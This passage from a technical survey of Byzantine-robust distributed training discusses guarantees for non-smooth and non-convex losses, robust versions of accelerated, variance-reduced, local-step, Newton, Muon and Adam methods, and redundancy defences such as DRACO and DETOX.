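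Bolte, Le and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this pattern in *Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions*. A *subgradient* of a convex function F at w is a vector g with F(v) ≥ F(w) + ⟨g, v − w⟩ for every v. A function has many subgradients at a kink. For example, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |x| at zero. Bolte and colleagues assume that each step uses a subgradient with an error of at most ε. They also assume that the loss is convex, Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), increasing towards infinity in all directions, and *semialgebraic*, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph.

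The floor on the excess loss is then of order ε² if the loss is quadratic near its minimum and ε^(4/3) if it is quartic. If the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the minimum, there is no floor for small enough ε. The remaining error comes from the step size and disappears with shorter steps and more rounds. The theorem is not about Byzantine workers, but it applies to them whenever a robust rule keeps the server's vector within ε of a subgradient of F. For convex losses, the average of honest subgradients is a subgradient of F, so with exact subgradients and B = 0 one can take ε = √κ · G.

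Kinks can remove the ambiguity that made a floor unavoidable for smooth losses. In the earlier example, eight of ten workers had the loss x²/2 and two had (x − 1)²/2, and the server had no way to determine whether the best model was 0 or 0.25. Suppose instead that eight have |x| and two have |x − 1|. If the two unusual workers are Byzantine, the best model is 0. If they are honest and two of the others are Byzantine, F is (6|x| + 2|x − 1|)/8, which also has its minimum at 0. The server can therefore return 0 without identifying the honest workers.

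The minimum of a sum of absolute values is a median, which a few extreme workers can't move when most of the others agree. When the workers are more evenly split, a few can move it a long way. Suppose five workers have the loss |x|, five have |x − 1|, and any two may be Byzantine. The best model for the honest workers can be 0 or 1, depending on which two are Byzantine. The server can't tell which, so any model it chooses may be off by at least 0.5. If the losses are x² and (x − 1)² instead, the best model is between 0.375 and 0.625, so the server can choose 0.5 and be off by at most 0.125.

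### Guarantees for convex losses with kinks

We can prove guarantees about a convex loss without showing that its gradient becomes small. Alistarh and colleagues prove versions of their ByzantineSGD results for non-smooth losses, both convex and strongly convex. Their proof goes from inner products to the loss using only the inequality that defines a subgradient, so that step still holds at a kink.

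In *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors*, Gösgens and Van Parys (2025) study how a single optimiser should choose its steps when an attacker corrupts its subgradients. They assume that true subgradients have length at most M and that training starts within a distance D of a minimum. The attacker may spread the errors over N rounds in any way, as long as their squared lengths sum to at most E².

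The usual method takes N equal steps of about D/(M√N) and averages the models. Its excess loss is then at least E²D/(8M√N) on some problem, so doubling E quadruples this error. Gösgens and Van Parys design step sizes for which the excess loss is at most about

(DM/√N)(1 + E/M),

which grows only linearly with E. They prove that this is close to the best possible for a broad class of methods.

For example, let D = M = 1, N = 10,000 and E = 50. The attacker can cancel a subgradient of length 1 in a quarter of the rounds. The usual method can end with an excess loss of about 3, even though it started with at most 1. The new method guarantees an excess loss of at most about 0.5. Its first steps are about a fiftieth of the usual length, so early errors can't move the model far. It returns the last model without averaging. Choosing these steps requires knowing E and N in advance.

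Byzantine workers can usually attack in every round. If they cause an error of Δ each time, E is Δ√N and the bound becomes DM/√N + DΔ. The second term is a floor, similar to the one for smooth convex losses. The bound covers every loss that meets the assumptions, including very flat ones, so it does not reflect the extra protection that |x| has.

#### Networks without a server

*Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (Kuwaranancharoen, Xin and Sundaram, 2024) considers machines that exchange models directly with their neighbours. Their losses must be convex with bounded subgradients, which allows |x| but excludes x², and each loss must have a bounded set of minima. No honest machine may have more than b Byzantine neighbours.

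Each honest machine first minimises its own loss. The machines then move towards a common reference point by trimming and averaging these local minima, coordinate by coordinate. At the same time, each machine repeatedly discards up to b neighbours' models that are farther from its estimate of the reference point than its own model is, averages the rest, and takes a subgradient step of size proportional to 1/t.

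The honest machines' models converge to a ball around the reference point, and the ball also contains the true minimum of F. Its radius depends on how far the honest machines' own minima are from the reference point and on how directly their subgradients point away from those minima. If the losses have the form |x − a|, the radius is the largest of these distances. If they are shifted copies of √(x² + 100y²), the subgradients can be almost perpendicular to the direction away from the minimum, and the radius is about five times that distance. For a given reference point, the radius does not shrink when fewer machines are Byzantine. The theorem therefore limits the damage but doesn't guarantee an accurate model.

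The machines also need many connections. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of machines, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The proof that all honest models become identical requires r = (2d + 1)b + 1 for d parameters, which is over two million for a model with a million parameters and b = 1. A simpler version of the algorithm requires only r = 2b + 1, but its models may remain different.

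#### When the data smooth out the kink

The loss on each data point can have a kink while the expected loss is smooth, because different data points have their kinks in different places. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026) use this in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* for support vector machines, which separate two classes of data with the *hinge loss*. This loss is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin and rises linearly otherwise. The paper also covers quantile regression, whose loss has a kink, and regression with the pseudo-Huber loss, a smooth version of the absolute value.

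The workers send subgradients to one machine, which must be honest. It combines them with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean or median, then fits a model to its own data with a penalty that sets most parameters to zero. In the fit, it uses the combined vector to correct for the difference between its own data and the data across all machines.

Let d be the number of parameters, p the number that are truly non-zero, m the number of data points per worker, N the total number, and β the fraction trimmed at each end. After one round with the hinge loss and the trimmed mean, the distance from the best parameters is at most of order

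√(p log d / N) + β√(p log d / m) + p^(3/2) log d / m^(3/4).

The first term is the usual statistical error, and the second is the effect of the attackers. The third comes from using only one machine's loss in the fit. For the smooth pseudo-Huber loss, the corresponding term falls in proportion to 1/m. Ignoring constants, with d = 1,000, p = 5 and m = 100,000, the third term is about 0.014 for the hinge loss and 0.002 for the pseudo-Huber loss. The kink therefore reduces accuracy even though the expected loss is smooth.

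Wang and colleagues state that further rounds reduce the total error to √(p log d / N), the same as for one machine with all the data. This can be true only if few workers are Byzantine, because the lower bound of Yin and colleagues implies that n workers can't generally reach this accuracy when the Byzantine fraction is much more than 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 workers.

The assumptions are also strict. All data must come from one distribution, the starting estimate must already be good, and only a few parameters can matter. The density of the data near the hinge must be positive and bounded so that the expected loss has usable curvature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions may be restrictive in applications.

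#### Keeping the kink out of the messages

Attackers have less opportunity to exploit a kink in a part of the loss that every honest machine already knows. A common example is the penalty λ|x|, which pushes unimportant parameters to exactly zero. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prox-DBRO-VR*, assume that each machine has a smooth, strongly convex loss that depends on its own data, and that all honest machines share one convex penalty that may have kinks but doesn't depend on the data.

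Each machine takes a gradient step on its smooth loss and then handles the penalty g with a *proximal step*, which moves from x to the point y that minimises g(y) + (y − x)²/(2γ). If g(x) = λ|x|, this step moves x towards zero by γλ and stops at zero if it gets there. Applying a proximal step to two points never increases the distance between them, so it can't amplify an error that attackers have caused.

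The penalty can also prevent small gradient errors from moving the minimum. Suppose the smooth loss is (x − 0.3)²/2 and the penalty is 0.5|x|. Their sum has its minimum at zero, and it stays there if attackers shift the smooth loss's gradient by up to 0.2 in either direction.

Hu and colleagues prove convergence to a ball around the optimum in networks without a server. With a constant step size, the distance to the ball shrinks by a constant factor per round. They place no limit on the number of Byzantine machines and require only that the honest ones form a connected network. Convergence to a ball is a weak guarantee on its own, because a machine that ignored all its neighbours would also converge to a point a fixed distance from the optimum. The size of the ball therefore matters, and the analysis shows a trade-off between making it smaller and resisting attackers.

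### Losses that are neither convex nor smooth

No published Byzantine-robust guarantee appears to cover losses that are neither convex nor smooth, such as those of most ReLU networks. Researchers have studied such losses in distributed training without attackers. For example, Kungurtsev (2019), in *Distributed Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, assumes only that each machine's loss is locally Lipschitz.

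The closest result, another theorem by Bolte and colleagues, replaces subgradients with the *Clarke subdifferential*, the set of all weighted averages of the gradients found arbitrarily close to a point. If every step uses a vector within ε of this set, short steps eventually keep the model within about Cε^ρ of points where the set contains zero. C, ρ and the threshold that ε must stay below all depend on the geometry of the loss. The loss must again be Lipschitz and semialgebraic, and the points with small subgradients must lie in a bounded region. The two-weight network violates the last condition because its minima form a curve that extends to infinity.

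Using the theorem against Byzantine workers raises a further problem. Suppose one honest worker has the loss ReLU(x) and the other has −ReLU(−x). Their average is x/2, which has slope 1/2 everywhere. But software sets the derivative of a ReLU unit to 0 at its kink, so at x = 0 both workers send 0 and the average gradient is 0 instead of 1/2. According to Bolte and colleagues, ordinary training avoids such false stationary points for almost all starting points and step sizes, but attackers who know the model could deliberately move it onto one.

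A proof would first need a realistic definition of success. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) cites a 2020 result that no method can guarantee finding a point with a nearly zero Clarke subgradient within a finite number of gradient computations for every Lipschitz loss. Researchers therefore often aim for *Goldstein stationarity*, which requires some weighted average of the gradients within a distance δ of the model to be close to zero. For |x|, every point less than δ from zero passes this test, because the gradients 1 and −1 both occur within distance δ and can average to zero. The test is weak because passing it does not imply Clarke stationarity even for convex functions, as *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes.

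One way to reach this goal would be to smooth the loss by averaging it over all points within δ of the model. For example, this turns |x| into a parabola near zero, with curvature 1/δ. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) notes that stationary points of a smoothed loss satisfy the Goldstein condition for the original loss. *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction* (2026) uses smoothing in federated learning, though apparently without Byzantine workers.

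An honest worker could estimate the gradient of its smoothed loss by computing an ordinary gradient at a random point near the model. Such a point almost never lies on a kink, so this would avoid the false stationary points. One could then apply the existing theorems for smooth losses and worker momentum to the smoothed loss. The floors in those theorems do not depend on L, so a small δ would slow training without raising the floor. Smoothing would also reduce disagreement near kinks. For the losses |x − 0.01| and |x + 0.01| with δ = 0.1, the gradients near zero would differ from their mean by 0.1 instead of 1.

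A different approach would suit *weakly convex* losses, which become convex after adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² for some ρ. The function |x² − 1| is weakly convex with ρ = 2. *Proximally Guided Stochastic Subgradient Method for Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Problems* (2017) proves that the loss of robust phase retrieval, the problem of reconstructing a signal from measurements that have lost their signs, is also weakly convex. Weak convexity allows kinks that point down, like the one in |x|, but not kinks that point up, like the one in −|x|. It therefore excludes the losses of many ReLU networks. For example, the loss (1 − ReLU(w))² has an upward kink at zero because it is flat to the left and has slope −2 just to the right.

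For a weakly convex loss, let ŵ be the point v that minimises F(v) + ρ‖v − w‖², and let D be its distance from w. Unlike the gradient of |x|, this distance shrinks as the model approaches a minimum. Weak convexity implies that any subgradient g at w satisfies ⟨g, w − ŵ⟩ ≥ ρD². If the server's error is at most Δ, it reduces this inner product by at most ΔD, so a short enough step brings the model closer to ŵ whenever D is larger than Δ/ρ. That step also lowers the minimum of F(v) + ρ‖v − w‖², which could replace the loss in the descent argument. This suggests that training can reduce D to about Δ/ρ when workers send exact subgradients. With noisy subgradients, the proof would still need a replacement for the bound on momentum's lag.

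Both approaches assume bounded subgradients, as does much of the current theory, including *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026). Networks whose gradients grow with their weights violate this assumption. A theorem for ordinary ReLU networks would have to handle both unbounded gradients and kinks. The proof for Byz-NSGDM allows only unbounded gradients, and most results for convex losses allow only kinks.

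## Do the guarantees hold for other training algorithms?

Most of the guarantees so far are for gradient descent and SGD, with or without momentum. Engineers train most large neural networks with other algorithms, such as Adam, and researchers have developed many faster ones. The reduction to inexact gradients suggests that we could protect all these algorithms by computing the gradient with a robust rule and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

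The reduction extends the guarantees to any algorithm that uses only gradients at a shared model and has a convergence proof that allows for errors in them. A defence's guarantees still depend on the algorithm, because algorithms differ in how much error they tolerate, and some have workers send vectors that aren't gradients at a shared model.

### Accelerated gradient descent

In a narrow trough such as x² + 100y², gradient descent needs steps short enough for the steep y direction, so it moves slowly along the flatter x direction. Accelerated methods also use the direction of earlier steps, which builds up speed along x. The number of rounds then grows with √(L/μ) instead of L/μ, so for L/μ = 100 it is 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

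Gaucher and colleagues prove that a robust version can reach this speed if F is smooth and strongly convex. The server keeps two models, u and v. In each iteration, it takes a weighted average of them, collects gradients there, and steps from the average to a new v. It then uses gradients collected at the new v to update u. Both times, it combines the workers' gradients with a robust rule. Even with two exchanges per iteration, the method needs about 20 exchanges in this example instead of 100.

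The accelerated method's error floor is of order κG²/μ, the same as for plain gradient descent. Several earlier analyses of accelerated methods gave a floor √(L/μ) times as high. However, the theorem for the accelerated method sets a stricter limit on κB², the part of the error that grows with the gradient. It requires κB² < 1/16, compared with κB² < 1 for plain gradient descent, and it guarantees the full speed only if κB² is also at most of order 1/√(L/μ).

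Suppose half the honest workers have the loss x² + 200y² and the other half have 3x² + 200y². Then L/μ is 100 and B² is 1/4. With 20 workers and the Huber-type rule, the proof for plain gradient descent covers up to five Byzantine workers, while the proof for the accelerated method covers only one.

If L/μ is the only information available about the workers, the server has to allow for a B² of order L/μ. Gaucher and colleagues calculate that plain gradient descent then tolerates a Byzantine fraction of order 1/(L/μ), and their accelerated method a fraction of order 1/(L/μ)^1.5. Ignoring constants, when L/μ is 100, plain gradient descent tolerates ten Byzantine workers in 1,000 and the accelerated method tolerates one.

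### When the server has a similar loss

A server with a small clean dataset, or with one worker it trusts, can compute a loss P that resembles F. Gaucher and colleagues use such a loss in a method called PIGS. The workers send gradients at w, and the server combines them robustly into R, as in gradient descent. But instead of stepping along R, it looks for the model v that minimises

P(v) + ⟨R − ∇P(w), v⟩ + ‖v − w‖²/(2η).

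The first two terms approximate F, with the curvature of P and slope R at w. The last term limits the step. If F − P is smooth with constant Δ, the server can set η to 1/(2Δ), which may be much larger than the 1/L that gradient descent allows.

For example, let F be 50x² + y²/2 and P be 48x² + y²/2, so L/μ is 100 and Δ is 4. From (1, 1), an exact gradient step of size 1/100 leads to (0, 0.99), while PIGS moves to about (0.04, 0.89). Along y, the flat direction, PIGS covers 11% of the remaining distance per round, compared with 1% for the gradient step.

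The theorem requires F to be strongly convex. Applying it when some workers are Byzantine also requires the honest workers' losses to be convex, with Hessians that differ from one another by at most Δ. B² is then at most 2Δ²/μ², regardless of L. If honest workers draw their data from one distribution, Δ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data per worker. The table compares the methods for L/μ = 100 and Δ/μ = 4, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

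| Method | Rounds | Example | Tolerated Byzantine fraction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L/μ | 100 | 1/(L/μ) | 1% |
| Accelerated | √(L/μ) | 10 | 1/(L/μ)^1.5 | 0.1% |
| PIGS | Δ/μ | 4 | (μ/Δ)² | 6% |
| PIGS with acceleration | √(Δ/μ) | 2 | 1/(L/μ)² | 0.01% |

PIGS is faster than gradient descent but not more robust. The first two rows assume the worst B² for the given L/μ, and gradient descent would also tolerate about 6% Byzantine workers if the workers were as similar as PIGS requires. The missing constants also matter, because the PIGS theorem requires κB² < 1/4 and Δ/μ = 4 allows B² to be 32. With B² = 32, even a rule with the smallest possible κ satisfies the condition only if fewer than one worker in 130 is Byzantine.

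Experiments with logistic regression on handwritten digits broadly agree with the theory. Plain gradient descent was much slower than the other methods. PIGS tolerated about as many Byzantine workers as gradient descent, and the accelerated methods tolerated fewer. When workers held very different data, PIGS with acceleration was faster than PIGS alone but failed at a significantly lower fraction of Byzantine workers.

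### Variance reduction

Worker momentum averages out gradient noise over time. Variance reduction removes it faster by using the fact that each worker's dataset is finite. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a method, Byz-VR-MARINA. In a few randomly chosen rounds, honest workers compute gradients on all their data. In the other rounds, each computes how much the gradient on a small batch has changed since the previous model, and uses the change to update an earlier gradient estimate. Workers can compress these changes before sending them.

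If the model has moved only a little, the change is small and so is its noise, so honest messages are close together even with small batches. As with corrected momentum, this requires the losses on individual data points, as well as F, to be smooth. With 10,000 data points per worker and batches of 100, workers use all their data in about one round in 100, and each worker computes about 300 gradients per round on average.

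When all workers' data come from one distribution, Byz-VR-MARINA has no error floor, even for non-convex losses. Halving the gradient norm takes four times as many rounds, compared with eight times for corrected momentum and sixteen times for ordinary momentum. Under the PL condition, the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor per round. Byrd-SAGA, an earlier method that combined variance reduction with the geometric median, had a proof only for strongly convex losses, and its bound was much weaker. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the batches above and L/μ = 100, the formulas give about 500 rounds for Byz-VR-MARINA and over 100 million for Byrd-SAGA, ignoring constants and logarithms.

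Variance reduction can't remove heterogeneity. The proven upper bound on Byz-VR-MARINA's error floor is larger than the one for momentum by a factor equal to the dataset size divided by the batch size, which is 100 in this example. The real error may be lower.

Li and colleagues' corrected momentum avoids this factor and never needs a full pass over the data, but it takes more rounds to reach high accuracy. In their logistic regression experiments, where eight of the 20 workers were Byzantine, Byz-VR-MARINA converged quickly but fluctuated strongly under attack.

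### Several local steps between rounds

In federated learning, communication is often slower than computation, so workers usually take several SGD steps on their own data before reporting. Their models drift apart during these steps, so after the first step the workers no longer compute gradients at the same model.

Drift can cause errors even without attackers. Suppose one worker has the loss x²/2 and another has 3(x − 1)²/2, so F is lowest at x = 0.75. If each takes ten local steps of size 0.1 per round and the server averages the results, training settles at x = 0.60. With local steps of size 0.01, it settles at 0.73. The proofs therefore need short local steps, and they use smoothness to show that a small drift between models causes only a small difference between gradients.

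Local steps also reduce noise. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyses FedRo, in which the server applies a robust rule to the workers' updated models. An honest worker's update after K short steps is roughly an average of K gradients, so its variance is about σ²/K.

The paper also covers training in which the server contacts only a random sample of workers in each round, which is common when the workers are phones. The sample must be large enough to make a Byzantine majority unlikely. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine, they form a majority in about 5% of samples of five, but in only about one in 50,000 samples of 25.

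*Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposes RAGA, in which each honest worker sends the average of the gradients from its local steps and the server takes the geometric median. For smooth non-convex losses, the average squared gradient falls towards a floor at a rate close to 1/T^(2/3), faster than the 1/√T rate of worker momentum. But the floor includes a gradient-noise term that worker momentum removes. If Byzantine workers hold 15% of the data, the floor is about 12σ², where σ² measures the gradient noise, plus 24 times the largest squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the overall gradient.

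For strongly convex losses, Zuo and colleagues prove faster convergence to a floor on the excess loss. However, they also assume bounded gradients, which strong convexity allows only in a bounded region, and RAGA has no step that keeps the model in one. Gorbunov and colleagues criticise the analysis of an earlier compressed method for the same contradiction.

The experiments with RAGA used 50 workers and three local steps per round. On CIFAR-10, a small network reached 79.3% accuracy without attackers and 77.1% when Byzantine workers held 40% of the data, while accuracy with plain averaging fell to 10%. But the Byzantine workers sent only random Gaussian vectors, which are much easier to filter out than coordinated attacks.

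### Newton-type methods

Newton's method replaces the gradient with H⁻¹∇F(w), where H is the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, this leads straight to the minimum, whatever the condition number. In *Distributed Newton Can Communicate Less and Resist Byzantine Workers* (Ghosh, Maity and Mazumdar, 2020), each honest worker computes this vector from its own data and sends it to the server. The server discards the longest vectors, a fraction somewhat larger than the Byzantine fraction, and averages the rest.

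The honest workers' Hessians must now be close to one another, as must their gradients. The proof assumes that all workers draw their data from a common pool, that the loss is strongly convex, and that its Hessian changes at a limited rate. The distance to the optimum then shrinks very quickly at first, and later by a constant factor per round, until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of data points per worker.

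When workers hold different data, the method can converge to the wrong point even without attackers. For example, if two workers have losses x²/2 and 3(x − 1)²/2, each worker's Newton step leads to its own minimum, at 0 or 1. Training then settles at x = 0.5 instead of 0.75, where the average loss is lowest.

Discarding long vectors doesn't stop attackers from sending short ones that point the wrong way. Suppose ten workers have the same quadratic loss, and each honest worker sends the exact step to the minimum. If two of the ten are Byzantine and send the opposite vector, slightly shortened, and the server discards the three longest vectors and averages the rest, the model moves only 43% of the way to the minimum. It still converges, but needs more than one step.

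Without convexity, Newton's method can move toward a saddle point even when there is no attack. In the earlier example x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4, an exact Newton step from (0, 0.05) leads to (0, −0.00025), very close to the saddle point at the origin. Two of the same researchers later developed a method for non-convex losses that prevents this with a cubic penalty.

Newton steps also require a lot of computation for large models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, inverting a Hessian takes on the order of d³ operations for d parameters, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters, although approximate methods can reduce the number.

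### Muon

Muon updates a network's weight matrices. A matrix's *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of the momentum matrix to 1 and uses the result as a step. For example, it turns a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.01 into one with entries 1 and 1, so the weak direction gets as long a step as the strong one.

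This can amplify small errors. If attackers shift the second entry by −0.02, it becomes −0.01, and Muon's step in that direction has full size but the wrong sign. This does little damage to the loss because the gradient there is small. To first order, a step of length γ lowers the loss by 2.99γ instead of 3.01γ.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) analyses a version of Muon in which honest workers send momentum matrices, the server combines them with a robust rule, and Muon's step is computed from the result. The paper measures steps by their largest singular value (the *operator norm*) and gradients by the sum of their singular values (the *nuclear norm*). Its smoothness condition requires the nuclear norm of the change in each honest worker's gradient to be at most L times the operator norm of the step.

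This condition doesn't admit any new losses, because a function that is smooth in one pair of norms is smooth in every other, with a different constant. It still excludes losses with kinks or unbounded curvature. But the constant can change a lot. For r × r matrices, half the sum of the squared entries has L = 1 in the ordinary sense but L = r here.

#### The non-convex theorem

Heterogeneity now means the average nuclear-norm distance between honest gradients and their mean, which must be at most ζ + B‖∇F(w)‖. The aggregation rule must have an error of at most a times the average distance between two honest vectors. For smooth non-convex losses, Malinovsky and colleagues then bound the average gradient norm over K rounds, provided 4aB < 1. The part of the bound that remains with small steps and strong momentum is

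4aζ / (1 − 4aB).

Without Byzantine workers, the rest falls in proportion to 1/K^(1/4). *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) had proved the same rate for normalised SGD with momentum.

Malinovsky and colleagues warn that *a* can't in general be made small and is at least 1/2 in the worst case. In the earlier example of 17 workers that send 0 and three that send 1, a robust rule's error is 3/17, or 0.18, if the three are honest, while two honest vectors differ by 0.31 on average, so the ratio is 0.57. With one Byzantine worker in 1,000, the same calculation still gives 0.5, whereas the smallest possible κ is about 0.001. The usual definition of robustness avoids this problem because rare outliers increase the average squared distance much more than the average distance.

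The theorem's floor is therefore at least 2ζ, no matter how few workers are Byzantine. The condition 4aB < 1 also requires B < 1/2, which excludes even workers with losses x² and 3x². The paper also derives guarantees from squared distances, under separate conditions on the aggregation rule.

#### The star-convex theorem

A function is *star-convex* if its graph stays on or below the straight line from any point to a chosen minimum. Convexity requires this between every pair of points. For example, x²y² is star-convex around the origin but not convex, because it is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and positive halfway between them. The two-weight network's loss is not star-convex, because it has a stationary point at the origin that isn't a minimum.

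For star-convex losses, Malinovsky and colleagues add weight decay, which shrinks the model slightly before each step. The excess loss then falls by a constant factor per round towards a floor, with no limit on B. The heterogeneity part of this floor is at least 4ζ times the norm of the best model. If ζ is 0.01 and that norm is 10, the floor is at least 0.4.

Both theorems assume exact singular values, but Muon approximates its step with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. The paper extends the theorems to cover approximate steps with a known maximum error. It doesn't prove that the five rounds used in practice meet this condition.

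#### Experiments with Muon and AdamW

The main experiments trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. Five of the 25 workers were Byzantine, and the mix of classes in the data varied widely between workers. The server averaged the workers' momentum in random pairs and took an approximate geometric median of those averages. Under an attack that adapts to the honest workers' messages, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy. The next best method, which moves every parameter by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its momentum, reached 41.3%.

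Most of this gap comes from Muon's faster training. Without attackers, Muon reached 88.0% accuracy and the sign method 54.3%, so the attack lowered their accuracy by about 14 and 13 points respectively. Malinovsky and colleagues tested the difference more directly by starting Muon and normalised SGD from the same trained model. Reversed gradients then reduced Muon's accuracy by 1.9 points less than they reduced normalised SGD's. Under a second attack the difference was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

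Average accuracy also does not show how much the damage varies between classes. Under the adaptive attack, Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%. Accuracy under this attack was 73.4% without momentum and 82.7% when each new gradient had a weight of 0.3, but adding more momentum by lowering the weight to 0.03 reduced it to 51.0%.

An attack tuned to the defence did far more harm than the milder attacks in the main experiments. In each round, the attackers tried four false messages against the server's current aggregation rule before choosing one. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median and to 10.0% with plain averaging, so the robust rule still helped. Under the milder attacks, plain averaging had done at least as well as the robust rule in all twelve comparisons. Trying four messages is a very limited search, and a more thorough attacker might do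 more damage.

The paper also compares Muon with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, using the same robust rule. One task used ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10. The other trained a 38-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. Perplexity is per byte of text, and lower is better.

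| Task | Attack | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, accuracy | None | 66.5% | 64.7% |
| | Directional | 25.3% | 18.0% |
| | Reversed gradients | 31.7% | 21.5% |
| TinyStories, perplexity | None | 1.875 | 2.268 |
| | Directional | 1.938 | 2.358 |
| | Reversed gradients | 1.876 | 2.315 |

On ViT-Tiny, Muon and AdamW were almost equal without attackers, so Muon's smaller losses under attack suggest that it was more robust there. However, the Muon workers sent momentum while the AdamW workers sent plain gradients, which could explain part of the difference. On TinyStories, Muon was already better without attackers, and the attacks added little to the gap.

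### Adam

No published proof appears to cover Adam or AdamW with Byzantine workers. Convergence proofs exist for the setting without attackers, including one in *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions*, which Bolatov and colleagues cite. But the reduction to inexact gradients isn't enough to extend these proofs to Byzantine workers, because it limits only the overall size of the gradient error, while Adam scales each parameter's update separately.

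Adam divides each parameter's momentum by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. A parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradient is always 1. Adding an error of −0.002 to both gradients in every round would reverse the first parameter's steps but hardly affect the second's.

Attackers can also corrupt the running average. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, they could shift one entry of the gradient by 10, while honest values typically deviated by 0.01. If the honest gradient in this entry is also about 0.01, a single such shift raises the divisor from 0.01 to about 0.32 with Adam's usual settings, which makes the parameter's later steps about 30 times shorter. Even if the attackers then stop, the steps take about 5,800 rounds to return to half their normal length.

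A proof for Adam would therefore need to limit the error in each parameter's gradient relative to that parameter's gradients. Rules that work on each parameter separately, such as the trimmed mean or Bulyan, are a natural starting point because they exclude extreme values for each parameter. But they can still reverse the sign of a parameter's gradient when its honest gradients are small compared with their spread.

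## Can a defence work without assumptions about the loss?

Robust aggregation gives the server a slightly wrong gradient, and assumptions about the loss limit the harm from this error. A server that recovered the exact gradient would not need those assumptions. It can recover the exact gradient if it owns the data, because it can then give several workers the same task and compare their answers, or check an answer itself. These defences take extra computation, and most of them cannot be used when workers keep their data private.

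### Giving several workers the same gradient

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) recovers the exact gradient by majority vote. Suppose two of 45 workers are Byzantine. The server divides the workers into nine groups of five and each round's data into nine parts. All five workers in a group compute the gradient on the same part, so the honest ones send identical vectors. Even if both Byzantine workers are in one group, three of its five vectors agree. The server takes the majority vector from each group and adds up the nine results.

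If a round uses 180 examples, each worker processes 20 of them instead of four, so protection against two Byzantine workers takes five times the computation. To tolerate b Byzantine workers, DRACO needs 2b + 1 copies of each gradient. With four copies and two Byzantine workers, the server might receive two copies of one vector and two of another, with no way to determine which is right. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that no way of encoding the messages avoids this limit.

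With DRACO, the model after each round is exactly the one that training without attackers would have produced, whatever the shape of the loss. Attackers can't hold it at a saddle point or exploit a kink in the loss, and convergence proofs for ordinary training still apply, including those for Adam. The lower bound from heterogeneity doesn't apply, because the goal is to minimise the loss on the server's own data, which doesn't depend on which workers are honest. Like ordinary training, DRACO can still end in a poor minimum.

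The table shows the average seconds per round for ResNet-152, a large image-recognition network, on 45 workers, five of them Byzantine.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

DRACO's workers spent 13 times as long on gradients, but a round took only 2.3 times as long because communication was slow. On a faster network, the extra computation would matter more. The geometric median's time depends heavily on how the server computes it, so the comparison is weak evidence about faster approximations.

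The amount of computation also grows with the number of attackers. Ten Byzantine workers require 21 copies. If 49 of 99 workers are Byzantine, every worker has to process all the data in each round, so dividing the work no longer has any benefit.

### Using fewer copies

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) needs fewer copies because it tolerates a few wrong votes. The server puts the workers into random groups and takes a majority vote in each. It then averages the votes in batches and applies a robust rule, such as the geometric median, to the averages. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and groups of five, attackers have a 0.7% chance of holding a majority in any one group, so on average they control 0.13 groups out of 20. In general, the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of b.

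This defence still needs several assumptions, including that the groups are random from the attackers' point of view. Attackers who could choose which machines to corrupt after seeing the groups would need only nine machines to control three groups, which would give them 15% of the votes with less than 10% of the workers. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, report that simple attacks of this kind defeat DETOX. They add that DETOX's theory requires fewer than one worker in 40 to be Byzantine, a condition that this example does not meet.

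DETOX's gradient is also inexact, with an error of order σ/√B, where σ² is the variance of the gradient on one example and B is the number of examples used in a round. The error barely depends on the number of attackers. This bound requires a finite σ², and deriving a guarantee about the model from it again requires smoothness. The constants are also large, though Rajput and colleagues did not try to optimise them. For a failure probability of 2%, the theorem for the geometric median uses 590 batches of votes. With ten attackers it also requires groups of at least 11, so it applies only to systems with about 6,500 workers or more.

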